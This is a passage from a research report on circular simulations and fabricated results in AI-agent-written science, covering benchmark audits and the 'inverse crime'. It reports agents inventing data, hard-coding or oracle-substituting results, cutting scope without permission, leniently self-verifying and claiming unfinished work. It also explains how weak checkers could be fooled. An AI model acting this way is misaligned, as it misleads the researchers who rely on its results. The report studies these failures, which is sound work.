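| Silent protocol degradation | The agent changes the set-up without authorisation | 6 | A summariser trained from scratch instead of from the pretrained model |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | The run is too small for the method's advantage to appear | 4 | An image classifier that lost to older networks on a small dataset |
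| Quantitative key mismatch | Output names don't match what the checker expects | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |
| Incomplete execution | The agent stops early but claims full validation | 16 | An object detector with no results for a main dataset |

Thirteen runs had no faults and 17 had at least one, but not every fault makes a simulation circular. A mislabelled number is a clerical error, and a run that is too small can still contradict the claim, which a circular run cannot do.

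Only the five cases of method integrity collapse come close to being circular, and four of those involved the wrong tasks, missing comparisons or unstable training. The fifth concerned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering a question. According to Yu and colleagues' summary table, the answer generator failed to compile, so the agent substituted an oracle that used exact-match lookups to reach the expected scores. In their detailed account, however, retrieval failed and the model answered from memory, getting 1.8 per cent of answers exactly right compared with 42.1 per cent when retrieval worked. Because the score fell when retrieval failed, it was not fixed in advance. The study therefore documents at most one circular run, and its descriptions of that run are inconsistent.

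ABE-Ralph's main safeguard is a contract, a structured file that sets out what the reproduction must contain. It is written before the agent starts coding. The published example is for a method of searching text by meaning instead of by keyword. It lists the claim that the method beats keyword search, two datasets, the keyword baseline and the expected scores, such as placing the correct passage among the top 20 results about 78 per cent of the time, with 73 to 80 per cent acceptable. The contract also defines what would count as failure, such as keyword search doing equally well, and limits the computing time.

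A contract like this makes it harder to drop a baseline unnoticed or to change the claim afterwards. It also gives the agent the expected scores in advance, which is all it would need to write an oracle function or tune a parameter.

After the run, the framework verifies the work at three levels. The first is numerical. If m is the new method's score, b the baseline's score, and m* and b* the published values, a pass requires that

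m − b has the same sign as m* − b*, and |m − m*| / |m*| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance. The new method must win or lose as it did in the original paper, by roughly the right score. At the second level, a language model acts as a senior reviewer and judges whether the evidence supports the claims.

The third level compares the structure of the code. The framework parses the program into a syntax tree, works out which functions call which, and compares this call graph with one for the reference method. The similarity must exceed a threshold, and every component that the contract marks as critical must be present. A program that replaces a neural network with an empty function should therefore fail.

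The algorithms in the appendix are much weaker than this description. The numerical check only confirms that the datasets and the method appear in the results file. The reviewing model receives the claims and the report, but not the code. The structural check only searches the main program for the names of critical components, so a component could be present without affecting the output. The example contract doesn't name any critical components, so the structural check has nothing to search for.

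The framework also classifies faults by searching for particular words. The words for method integrity collapse include "oracle" and "substituted", which an agent that used an oracle without disclosing it would have no reason to write.

Yu and colleagues removed each level of checking in turn to see which mattered most. The average score was 44.2 with every level in place, and it fell by 5.5 points without the reviewer, 1.6 without the structural check and 0.7 without the numerical check. They interpret this as evidence that the reviewer contributes most to containing the faults. But they removed each level by deleting instructions from the agent's prompts, and the score combines things like code layout, crashes and completeness. The experiment therefore shows which instructions improved the agent's work. To measure how many circular programs each level would catch, they would have had to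 plant known faults.

ABE-Ralph's headline result is a "robust execution rate" of 93 per cent, or about 28 of the 30 runs. This is evidence that the framework copes well with crashes, missing software and memory limits, but not that the experiments were sound. Only 13 runs were clean, so at least 15 of the 28 had one or more of the faults in the table. An oracle function would probably raise the execution rate, because a lookup rarely crashes.

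All 30 methods come from machine learning, where a reproduction usually has a public dataset and a published score to compare with. A physics simulation may have neither, and it involves conservation laws and approximations that these contracts were not designed to cover. The proportions in the table may be quite different for physics simulations.

### Two cases from fusion software

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes how Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Idaho National Laboratory to add two validation cases to TMAP8. This program simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor.

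In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to implement a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic as it heats up. Radiation damage creates defects that trap tritium, and heating repairs the defects and frees it. The agent left out the last term of the equation for trapped tritium:

```python
dCT = trap * empty * C / N - release * CT                  # first version
dCT = trap * empty * C / N - release * CT - repair * CT    # corrected
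```

Without the repair term, the program overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly when defects healed. The agent had reproduced the omission from the original paper, and Bhave and colleagues found it through human review and testing.

This was an ordinary error, because the program still calculated the tritium release from its equations, and the measured release could contradict the result. But comparing the program with the published equation could not have revealed the error, because both lacked the same term. It would have been circular to use the first version to show that trapped tritium is insensitive to the repair of defects.

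The other case concerned deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin oxide layer. The developer asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to read the measurements off a published graph. The agent captured some of the trends but left out some data points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. Someone eventually had to digitise the graph by hand.

The invented points were false data, which is a serious fault, but they didn't in themselves make the comparison circular, because a model could have disagreed with them whether it was correct or wrong. The comparison would have been circular if the agent had generated the points from the model under test, but Bhave and colleagues don't report that it did.

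Their study comes closest to circularity when it fits parameters to the measured data, a standard practice that they disclose. With parameters from the original paper, the tritium simulation differed from the measured release curve by 23.1 per cent. The agent then helped to set up an automatic search that adjusted eight parameters to match the curve, which reduced the error to 9.2 per cent. Because the search used that same curve as its target, the closer fit is not independent evidence that the model is right. The original experimenters had irradiated other samples to different doses, and predicting the release from one of those with the eight values held fixed would be a real test.

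## When the same model makes the data and analyses them

The tritium study adjusted eight parameters until its simulation matched a measured curve. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, because it works back from measurements to their causes. The forward problem here would be to calculate how much tritium escapes from a ceramic whose properties are known. *AdjointFlow* (Hanold, Boffi and colleagues, 2026) writes the forward problem as y = F(m), where m is the unknown and y is the data. The inverse problem is to recover m from y. Hospital scanners solve one when they turn X-ray measurements into a picture of the inside of the body.

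Many inverse problems are ill-posed, so a small error in the data can cause a large error in the answer. Researchers therefore test an inversion method on synthetic data first. They choose a value of m, calculate the data it would produce, and check whether the method recovers that value. Using the same discrete model to produce the data and analyse them is called the inverse crime, and it makes the test misleading because the model's errors cancel.

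The term "inverse crime" comes from research on finding an object's shape from the waves it scatters. Colton and Kress (2017), in *Looking Back on Inverse Scattering Theory*, recall that researchers could test forward programs against exact solutions, but tested inverse programs on synthetic data because they had no exact solution for a plane wave striking an obstacle. New inversion algorithms multiplied in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and some of the tests turned out to be trivial. As far as Colton and Kress know, the term first appeared in print in their monograph. They date the first edition to 1993, although Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, cites it as 1992. Their rule was that the program generating the data should have "no connection" to the program inverting them.

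### A decay rate that comes back perfect

Suppose a substance decays at a rate proportional to the amount left, so that dy/dt = −ky, starting from y(0) = 1. An analyst wants to find k from one measurement at time 1. The exact solution is y = e^(−kt) and the true value of k is 1, so a perfect instrument would read e^(−1), or about 0.368.

The analyst's program uses Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. With steps of 0.5, each step multiplies the amount by 1 − k/2. Two steps give

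y(1) = (1 − k/2)²

and solving for k gives

k = 2(1 − √y(1))

To test the program, the analyst sets k = 1 and generates a synthetic measurement with the same two steps, which gives 0.5², or 0.25. Inverting 0.25 gives k = 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, the correct value. But inverting the real reading of 0.368 gives k = 0.787, an error of 21 per cent that the test did not detect.

Euler's method removes too much of the substance in each step, because real decay slows down as the substance runs out. This makes the final amount too low when the program generates data. When the program estimates k from data, the same error makes the estimate too low, because a smaller k is enough to reproduce the observed drop. The two errors cancel in the synthetic test, but only the second occurs with a real measurement. *Numerical Methods for the Inverse Problem of Density Functional Theory* (2017), on working back from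 the density of electrons to the forces on them, defines the inverse crime by this cancellation. It warns that methods relying on it will probably fail on experimental data.

A cruder program would also pass. With one step instead of two, y(1) = 1 − k, and the program still recovers the planted value exactly, although it would get 0.632 from the real reading. The check therefore can't test whether the method measures decay rates accurately, because it passes however inaccurate the method is.

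The online course chapter *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* separates the errors in a formula:

data = Kx + model error + noise

Here K is the model used for the inversion and x is the true object. The model error is the part of the real measurement that K does not reproduce. In the decay example it is 0.368 − 0.25 = 0.118. Generating the data with K sets this error to zero before the test begins.

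### Wirgin's objections

Wirgin doubted that same-model inversions are always trivial. He studied the simplest case, with one unknown and one measurement, so that he could solve the equations by hand.

He found that the same model can return false answers alongside the true one. This happens in the decay example, where (1 − k/2)² = 0.25 has two solutions, k = 1 and k = 3. A second measurement at time 0.5 would rule out k = 3, which makes the amount then −0.5. Euler's method introduces this false answer, since the exact equation has only one solution for any reading.

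In another of Wirgin's examples the ambiguity is physical. An observer tries to locate a flat mirror from the phase of a reflected wave, but the phase repeats every half wavelength. Suppose the mirror is 0.5 metres away and the observer knows it is within a metre. With a wavelength of 0.4 metres, distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 metres fit the phase as well as the true distance does. With a second wavelength of 0.6 metres, only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres fit, so 0.5 metres is the only distance consistent with both. Here researchers can use a same-model calculation to find a real difficulty and see that measuring at a second wavelength would resolve it.

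Wirgin also argued that following the "no connection" rule can make the answers less accurate. If the data come from a model with a linear and a quadratic term, a₁p + a₂p², and the inversion uses only the linear term, the relative error in p is |a₂p/a₁|, which may be large. He concluded that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not follow the rule.

That conclusion doesn't hold for a test. An analyst can choose the model behind synthetic data but not the process behind real data. Dropping the quadratic term from the generator would reduce the error in the test to zero but leave the error on real measurements unchanged. Wirgin himself notes that nobody risks committing the inverse crime with real data, because the exact model behind them is unknown.

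He had a better case when he asked what "no connection" means, because a generator can differ from the analyst's model and still be a poor choice. Backward Euler, for example, uses the rate at the end of each step instead of the start. Two of its steps give y(1) = 0.444, from which the analyst's program estimates k = 0.667. The apparent error is 33 per cent, but the error on real data is 21 per cent. The generator needs to be closer to reality than the model used for the inversion.

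### What a same-model test is good for

Programmers have a good reason to begin with an inverse crime. If a program can't recover a known answer from noise-free data made by its own model, it probably has a bug. Lionheart's *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a 2003 review of a technique that maps the body's electrical conductivity from electrodes on the skin, describes an inverse crime as the natural first test. In the decay example, a programmer who forgot the square root would get k = 1.5 from the reading of 0.25 and immediately know something was wrong.

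The test can also show whether the measurements determine the answer. If the analyst had measured the substance only at time 0, every value of k would fit, and no improvement to the solver would help.

These uses count as verification, but that defence no longer holds once the author cites the recovered value as evidence of accuracy on real measurements. Lionheart asks for an independent forward model from the next round of testing, when the code works and the researcher wants to know how well the method performs. He accepts inverse crimes in conference talks about unfinished work if the speaker discloses them, but thinks journal papers should avoid them. He also admits that his own work contains examples.

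### Changing the grid, the solver or the noise

Lionheart recommends, as a minimum, generating the data on a mesh that is much finer than the inversion's mesh and is not made by subdividing its cells. A subdivided mesh keeps all the original cell boundaries, so an object drawn along them would still fit the inversion's mesh perfectly.

The decay example shows how much the choice of generator matters. In each row of the table, the true k is 1 and the analyst estimates it with the original two Euler steps.

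| Source of the test data | y(1) | Recovered k | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two Euler steps | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0 |
| The same, with the reading 1 per cent too high | 0.2525 | 0.995 | 0.5 per cent |
| Four Euler steps | 0.316 | 0.875 | 12.5 per cent |
| 100 Euler steps | 0.366 | 0.790 | 21.0 per cent |
| Exact solution | 0.368 | 0.787 | 21.3 per cent |

Doubling the number of steps reveals only a little over half of the error. An author could truthfully report using a different grid and still make the method look much better than it is.

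Adding noise to the test reveals almost nothing here. If the analyst repeated the test with many small random errors, the results would cluster around 1, and the analyst could report a narrow error bar around a value that the method would never get from real data.

Adding noise reveals more when the problem is ill-posed. The textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* blurs a signal at 64 points and then sharpens it by reversing the same calculation. The recovery looks perfect without noise but is useless with 1 per cent noise, because the reversal magnifies tiny errors. The chapter then removes the inverse crime by widening the blur from 0.04 to 0.041, calculating it at 1,000 points and interpolating to the original 64. The sharpened signal now has visible errors even without noise.

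Lionheart also warns that independent random errors poorly imitate most real ones, because a patient's movement or a badly attached electrode disturbs many readings together. The amount of noise is often unclear too. "5 per cent noise" could mean 5 per cent of each voltage or 5 per cent of the largest voltage, which might swamp the small ones.

A mismatch between the two models may also be too weak to matter. *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* includes a program that recovers a 40-point signal twice, once from data that match the inversion model and once from slightly blurred data. The errors are 0.0191 and 0.0189, so the mismatched test did slightly better. The program then prints a fixed sentence that calls the second experiment "less favorable" regardless of the results.

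None of these changes helps if both models share a wrong equation. Suppose that 5 per cent of the substance never decays. The real reading at time 1 is then 0.3995, and even the exact decay formula gives k = 0.918 instead of 1. No solver in the table would reveal this error, because they all use an equation in which all of the substance decays. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues more generally that simulation cannot reveal phenomena absent from the model, and concludes that AI systems doing science will also need physical experiments.

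### Imaging the heart

Electrocardiographic imaging reconstructs the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the body's surface. The problem is ill-posed because different patterns in the heart can produce similar readings on the skin. *Effects of Heart Rate and Ventricular Wall Thickness on Non-invasive Mapping* tested the technique on simulated heartbeats. To avoid the inverse crime, it used Salu's method to generate the skin readings from currents in the heart tissue, and Barr's method to invert them using voltages on a closed surface. The two methods use different matrices, so Barr's could not exactly undo Salu's.

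The researchers also simulated beats in enlarged and thick-walled hearts but reconstructed them all on a normal heart, as might happen if a patient's scan were out of date. With the most accurate of three versions of the inversion, the average correlation between the true and reconstructed activation maps was 0.87 for the normal heart, 0.77 for the enlarged one and 0.78 for the thick-walled one. A test that used the same heart for simulation and reconstruction could not have measured this loss of accuracy. Adding white noise in further runs increased the errors but preserved the differences between conditions.

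Both methods still assumed a uniform torso, but real torsos contain lungs and bone, which conduct electricity differently. The study cites earlier work that found the effect of these differences to be small. The case for ignoring them rests on that work, because these simulations couldn't have detected a large effect.

Cluitmans, Brooks and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and Opportunities of Electrocardiographic Imaging*, recommend testing on more than one kind of data, such as simulations together with animal experiments or patient recordings. They warn that researchers who rely on a single dataset may tune their algorithms to it. Few laboratories can collect every kind, so an international group set up a shared database, which then held 14 datasets from eight centres.

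In one experiment that Cluitmans and colleagues describe, physical data revealed a mistake that the correlation score did not. Researchers placed a heart in a torso-shaped tank and recorded directly from its surface. The imaging method showed a line where the electrical wave seemed to be blocked, but the direct recordings contained no such line. Direct recordings also have errors, which Cluitmans and colleagues ask researchers to report.

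### Imaging rock

Seismic surveys send waves into the ground and use the echoes to map the rock. The main imaging methods already contain a program that simulates waves. Trad and Sanchez say in *Toward Realistic Modelling, Imaging and Inversion Testing* that researchers commonly reuse that program to make test data. Data from real surveys are hard to obtain and take a long time to prepare.

When the simulation and the inversion share code, a flaw in the simulation can become useful information for the inversion. A simulated wave may bounce off the artificial edge of the model, which the real ground doesn't have, and pass through the rock again from another side. An inversion that runs on the same code reproduces these false echoes and uses them as extra data, which makes the rock easier to map. Trad and Sanchez suggest using different cell sizes for the simulation and the inversion so that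 the inversion can no longer reproduce the echoes. They say that adding random noise, a common response, does not address the problem.

Trad and Sanchez compared three images of a standard test model in which small reservoirs lie between and beneath bodies of salt. With data they had generated themselves, every reservoir was perfectly clear. With data from a third party, whose software and settings they did not know, the image was acceptable but worse. Data made with a different algorithm, and including waves that bounce more than once, gave an image of intermediate quality with considerable noise under the salt. They think most of the improvement in the first image came from leaving out the repeated bounces. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of shared code and simpler physics.

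Trad and Sanchez keep the same-model image as an upper limit on what the method could achieve. That is reasonable as long as nobody presents the limit as the expected performance.

The researchers also tried a laboratory model, a plate carrying two dense targets. A synthetic version of the experiment gave good results after one or two rounds of inversion. The real recordings were much harder to use, partly because the signal from the transducers reverberated. The inversion found the targets only after they subtracted a recording of the bare plate.

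### Methods that learn from examples

A machine-learning method may contain no forward model. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) used one Matlab function to simulate X-ray measurements for both training and testing. It argued that this was not an inverse crime, because the inversion used only the training examples and what the method had learned from them.

The argument is correct about the code, but the training examples contain the model's errors. If an analyst trained a curve on pairs of k and y(1) from the two-step Euler program, the curve would map 0.25 to k = 1. It would pass a test on new Euler data but, given the real reading of 0.368, would estimate k as about 0.787 instead of 1. *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* counts training and testing on data from the same simplified process as a form of the crime, which is the safer definition.

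### An agent that writes both halves

An AI agent that develops an inversion method on its own will probably commit the inverse crime unless something stops it. This is an inference from how agents work, not a measured result. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, as *Beyond fabrication* describes it, one agent does everything from choosing the research direction to writing the paper. If it has no suitable measurements, it must make its own test data, and by then it may already have written a forward model for the inversion:

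```python
def forward(k):
    y = 1.0
    for _ in range(2):
        y -= 0.5 * k * y
    return y

data = forward(1.0)                              # 0.25
k = brentq(lambda k: forward(k) - data, 0, 2)    # finds k = 1.0
```

Calling `forward` again is the quickest way to get data, and seismic researchers take the same shortcut. Replacing the `data` line with `data = np.exp(-1.0)` would expose the error, but it would also change the answer from 1.0, which looks like success, to 0.787, which looks like a bug. An agent trying to make its tests pass might "fix" the discrepancy by making the two models agree again.

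Asking the agent for a second solver helps only partly, because both solvers would come from the same reading of the problem and might share the same equation, boundary conditions and omissions. If the agent did not know that 5 per cent of the substance never decays, it would leave this out of both.

The system in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* also writes both the data generator and the analysis. It deliberately violates assumptions in some datasets, which is a partial safeguard, but a planning agent chooses the violations in advance, so they can't expose a failure that the agent didn't plan for. The synthetic data copy only the column names and types of the real data, not their natural variation, so passing is weak evidence of how precise the method will be in practice.

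Lionheart proposes blind trials to stop researchers from adjusting their settings until the known answer comes out, and such trials would also suit agents. Whoever sets the task can take real measurements, or generate data with a more detailed model, and withhold the true value and the generating code from the agent until it submits its answer.

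## Why AI agents write such simulations, and how often

The rate of circular simulations in AI-written research is unknown. Researchers have counted related faults, such as invented data and papers that misdescribe their own code, and some have read agents' logs to see what happened when a simulation became difficult. Their findings help explain why an agent might assume the result it was meant to test.

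### Fifteen open problems

The largest of these audits is the *Into the Unknown* benchmark of October 2026. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The 15 problems range from quantum computing to materials science. Graders had no reference answers, so each scientist listed the conditions that a successful follow-up had to meet. A Claude agent turned these notes into task instructions and grading questions, to which the scientists made 112 edits.

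Nine agents each attempted every problem, which produced 135 submissions. They had internet access and no time limit, and for six of the problems they had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Whenever an agent stopped, the software restarted it in the same workspace and prompted it to review its work, for up to five rounds.

To be valid, a submission needed integrity (no fabrication or unverifiable claims), completeness (the paper, code and records all there to grade) and sufficiency (results that reach the standard the scientist set). Each condition covered many questions, and under strict grading a submission had to pass every question to meet the condition. Only 21 submissions passed on integrity, one on completeness and none on sufficiency. If passing 90 per cent of the questions had been enough, 31 would have passed on integrity, 15 on completeness and 12 on sufficiency.

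OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity test on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it every time. Failing a single question is enough to fail a submission, so some failures were narrow. GPT-6-Astra passed 98 per cent of the integrity questions but still failed on four submissions. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 65 per cent, so its problems were much more extensive.

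The table lists the reasons for the 114 integrity failures. A submission can appear in several rows. The last column covers whether a circular simulation would be counted under each reason.

| Integrity failure | Submissions | Would it include a circular simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | Only if the paper misdescribes the code |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Not if the paper reports the program's real output |
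| False claims of completed work | 68 | Only if the paper claims a calculation that never ran |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Only if the agent fitted its model to the test data |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Possibly, if the grader notices the assumption |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | No |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Yes, if the program copies the answer |

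The last row would miss most of the programs this report covers, though it looks like the obvious one to quote. In the gate example, a grader looking for hard-coded results would catch the program that copied the target state. The grader could miss the program that applied an ideal gate, because it does a real matrix calculation, and the one with a typed-in quality parameter, because it does real arithmetic. Of the two hard-coded submissions, one came from Kimi-K3 and the other from GLM-5.3, both open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters.

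The integrity counts also depend on an AI grader. GPT-6-Astra judged every submission, including its own, four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four runs agreed. In a test on 52 submissions, all four runs reached the same integrity verdict 86.5 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess some of the papers, and the grader agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had met its research goal. But they didn't ask the scientists about integrity, and GPT-6-Astra had written none of the papers the scientists read. The comparison therefore can't show whether the grader was right about the 114 failures or graded its own submissions too leniently.

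### What happened during the runs

To find out why submissions failed, Lee and colleagues audited 64 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's messages, commands and results. They looked for three behaviours. Lenient self-verification means accepting a limited check as proof that the work is complete or correct. Insufficient backtracking means noticing an unmet requirement and reporting it instead of fixing it. Self-directed scope reduction means replacing required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

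A Claude agent proposed the labels and three of the researchers checked them. They disagreed on 36 of the 192 labels and settled those by discussion. Grouping the published labels by agent gives these totals:

| Agents | Runs audited | Lenient self-verification | Insufficient backtracking | Scope reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 | 35 | 35 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
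| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 | 17 | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| All | 64 | 58 | 34 | 21 |

The sample came from 105 of the 135 submissions. Lee and colleagues say that it spans all nine agents, but their list of audited runs includes only seven, which would account for the 105 submissions at 15 problems each. The two missing agents, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had the best and third-best integrity results, so the audited agents had weaker integrity results as a group than the full nine.

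One example of lenient self-verification has the same structure as a circular simulation. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a size parameter, 6 and 7. Its launcher, the program that starts the runs, included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher. In outline, it worked like this:

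```python
expected = launcher.runs                      # 41 runs
done = [r for r in expected if r.finished]    # 41 runs
```

The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never been scheduled. It could detect crashed runs, but not runs missing from the launcher's list. A checker that read the original plan would have found the gap. The agent kept trusting the 41 of 41 count in later reviews, so the restarts did not help.

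In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 came close to validating a simulation against the same theory that the simulation was meant to test. Its task was to find where a theory of energy transfer between laser beams in a magnetised plasma stops matching detailed simulations. To save computing time, it simulated a shorter stretch of plasma, and it decided in advance that the short runs had to reproduce published results within a set tolerance. Two of the four comparisons failed. The agent concluded that the test had been wrong, because the response depends on the length of the plasma, and compared the short runs with the theory's predictions instead. Three of the four comparisons then passed.

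A simulation accepted because it agrees with a theory is poor evidence about where that theory breaks down. The agent's physical argument may still be correct, and its paper disclosed the failed test. The replacement could still fail, as it did once.

The clearest circular argument in the published excerpts concerns a simulation of radiation damage in metals, although Lee and colleagues don't call it circular. The simulation combined two descriptions of the forces between atoms, one for cool atoms and one for very hot ones. A switching function set the weight of the hot description, from 0 to 1, based on each atom's temperature. Claude Opus 4.8 had to design a better function and show that it kept simulations stable at higher energies than the original did.

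The original paper attributed the instability to atoms that spend too long with a weight near 1. The agent took atomic temperatures from its existing runs and calculated the weight each function would assign at those temperatures. The original function gives a weight above 0.9 to any atom hotter than about 6,700 kelvin. With the settings from one of the agent's earlier tests, the new function doesn't reach 0.9 until about 50,000 kelvin. The agent was most interested in atoms between 8,000 and 15,000 kelvin, so the comparison was bound to favour the new function whether or not it made simulations more stable.

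When the agent wrote the analysis script, it put the conclusion in the opening comment, the graph's title and a note saved with the results. It later decided to base its stability claim on this analysis instead of a measured energy limit. It ran a few simulations at a higher energy, but both functions remained stable, so the simulations showed no advantage for the new one. The weight calculation is a reasonable way to design a switching function, but evidence of better stability would have required a run in which the original function failed and the new one did not.

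### Reproducing published physics

Graders can detect more wrong results when they already know the right ones. *PRBench*, which Qiu and colleagues released in March 2026, has 30 tasks from 11 areas of physics, contributed by more than 20 research groups at Peking University. An agent receives a published paper and instructions, writes the simulation from scratch and runs it on an isolated machine with limited memory and time. Experts have already reproduced each paper's results, but the agent cannot see the experts' code or data.

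Accuracy of the numbers counts for 60 per cent of the overall score, code for 30 per cent, and understanding the method and delivering the required files for 5 per cent each. Qiu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and software, three times on each task. The best, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34 per cent overall. It scored 78 per cent for understanding the method and 92 per cent for following instructions, but 43 per cent for code and 21 per cent for accuracy. No agent scored above 90 per cent on all four measures for any task. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

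The failures are still informative because many of them produced no error message. In a task on ultrafast laser pulses, the agent omitted one step before a Fourier transform, which moved the pulse out of the time window and left almost nothing to plot. In an electrodynamics task, the scripts ran to the end but produced no output. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from an odd result to its cause and rarely tested their code on a case with a known answer.

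Agents also failed by replacing the paper's method with a more familiar one. In the nuclear-structure task described earlier, the agent's fixed-field shortcut was to solve the Schrödinger equation for a single particle, a standard textbook problem. In a task on the force between quarks, the agent adopted a modern formulation that uses a quantity κ. It then misread the paper's k, which stood for the strength of the force, as κ, and mixed two incompatible sets of parameters.

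Some agents went on to invent data. Qiu and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which an agent writes a plausible simulation, runs into an error or a slow calculation, and then fills the output files with simple formulas or fixed values. The instructions prohibited this. Qiu and colleagues saw it in "several tasks" but don't say how many runs were affected.

A reproduction benchmark makes some circular programs easy to catch, because invented numbers usually disagree with the reference data. But the agent has the published results and could build them into the program, for example by adjusting a parameter to match a published curve. The grading agent looks for fabricated output, but such an adjustment would be harder to find.

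### Earlier accounts of invented results

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks, reports that about 80 per cent of results in AI-written research are fabricated or invalid. That figure comes from only ten tasks, on which the coding agent Claude Code ran the experiments using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI judge that could inspect the code and logs found that eight of the ten reports used synthetic or placeholder data in place of real results.

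The figure is therefore 8 out of 10 for one agent from early 2025. Human reviewers, who mainly read the papers, also noticed suspicious results. One pointed out that random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. Invented results like these are circular only if the agent generates them to agree with the claim.

*Into the Unknown* reports two hard-coded submissions out of 135, compared with the earlier eight in ten. The tasks and definitions differ, so the drop doesn't show that the problem has nearly disappeared. In 68 of the newer submissions, agents claimed work they had not done. Models can be compared more safely within the newer benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 failed the integrity test on all 15 problems and Opus 5.5 passed it on four.

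*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a 2026 account of four attempts at autonomous machine-learning research, describes agents that failed to question suspiciously good results. The system combined six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Code, which wrote the programs. Three of the four projects failed. In some experiments, the average error was exactly zero or the reward signal was a placeholder, but the agents still reported that the hypothesis had been validated.

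An error of exactly zero often means that the prediction and the correct answer came from the same source, as in the decay-rate test. The account includes no explanation of how the zero arose, so this case can't be counted as a confirmed circular result.

### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that agents invent or simplify results when something goes wrong. Chen and colleagues told their agent not to fabricate results, but it still did, and they traced the fabrications to crashes and missing software. Qiu and colleagues saw the same sequence in physics. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an agent replaced a planned search method with a basic learning algorithm after its training runs timed out. These observations come from logs, and we can't tell from them how often agents met an obstacle and dealt with it honestly. The small experiment on error messages described earlier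 adds some causal evidence, because two models stopped fabricating files when they received the errors in a different way.

Obstacles explain oracle functions and default values better than they explain ideal gates. An agent can write the matrix for a perfect gate on its first attempt, without first running into an error. Textbook habits are a more likely cause of ideal gates, because textbooks and tutorials usually present a gate as an exact matrix. The nuclear-structure and quark tasks are direct evidence that agents substitute familiar methods. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* similarly reports that Claude Code kept returning to outdated software packages despite instructions to use newer ones. These cases are consistent with agents falling back on what was common in their training data, but none of the researchers tested this by changing the training data.

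Limited computing power is sometimes a problem. In *PRBench*, agents ran out of memory by building enormous matrices when a compact representation would have fitted. But agents also took shortcuts when they had plenty of time. During the radiation-damage project, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that it had a budget for only 25 to 30 simulations and shortened them, although the benchmark had no time limit. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different problems, they found almost no relationship between running time and the share of integrity questions passed. More computing power would remove some reasons to take shortcuts, but it helps only if the agent uses it.

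Vague requests cannot be the whole explanation, because the *Into the Unknown* instructions stated every condition in advance, including the integrity rules, and 114 submissions still broke at least one of them. Vagueness probably matters more for technical details. Qiu and colleagues found that when a paper didn't specify a starting value or a convergence rule, agents made a generic choice instead of working out what the problem needed. A user who only asks an agent to show that a pulse works leaves many more gaps than these benchmarks did. None of the studies gave agents the same problem with both vague and precise instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

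Many researchers suspect that training is the cause. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to favor output that looks complete and free of errors. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* attributes the problem to training with human feedback, which rewards a model for being agreeable and helpful. Both explanations are hypotheses. The Claude results offer some indirect support. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 used the same software, tasks and limits, so the improvement in integrity must come mainly from the model. Better training incentives could explain that improvement, but so could greater ability. To separate these two explanations, a developer would have to train otherwise similar models with and without rewards for passing checks.

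The effect of pressure to finish is also hard to isolate, because every benchmark here asks for a finished product, and an agent that only explained why its simulation failed would score badly. An experiment could test for this effect by giving some agents full credit for an honest report of failure. If those agents fabricated less than the others, the demand for a finished product would be part of the cause.

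Weak checking allows an assumed result to go unnoticed, whatever led the agent to assume it. Circular simulations are harder to catch than ordinary bugs, which may produce a strange number. They produce the expected number, so even an agent that investigates every anomaly has nothing to investigate.

### Why the rate remains unknown

The integrity test in *Into the Unknown* would catch many dishonest circular simulations, such as one whose paper describes a full calculation when the code uses a lookup table. It could miss a circular simulation that is described honestly, such as the one in the falling-ball paper, which openly left out air resistance.

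Some grading questions address circularity. In the plasma-wave task, a program that kept only the states with one flipped spin would run faster but remove the nonlinear effects, and a paper could then report that the interaction doesn't produce them. The task instructions prohibit this shortcut and require logs of the full calculation. But the rule applies only to this task, and the published failure categories don't include a separate one for violations of it.

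The trajectory audit can't supply the missing count because Lee and colleagues chose their three categories before they read the records, and a circular argument could fall under any of them or none. They labelled the switching-function case as scope reduction, among other things. Yu and colleagues' audit can't supply it either, because it covers only machine learning.

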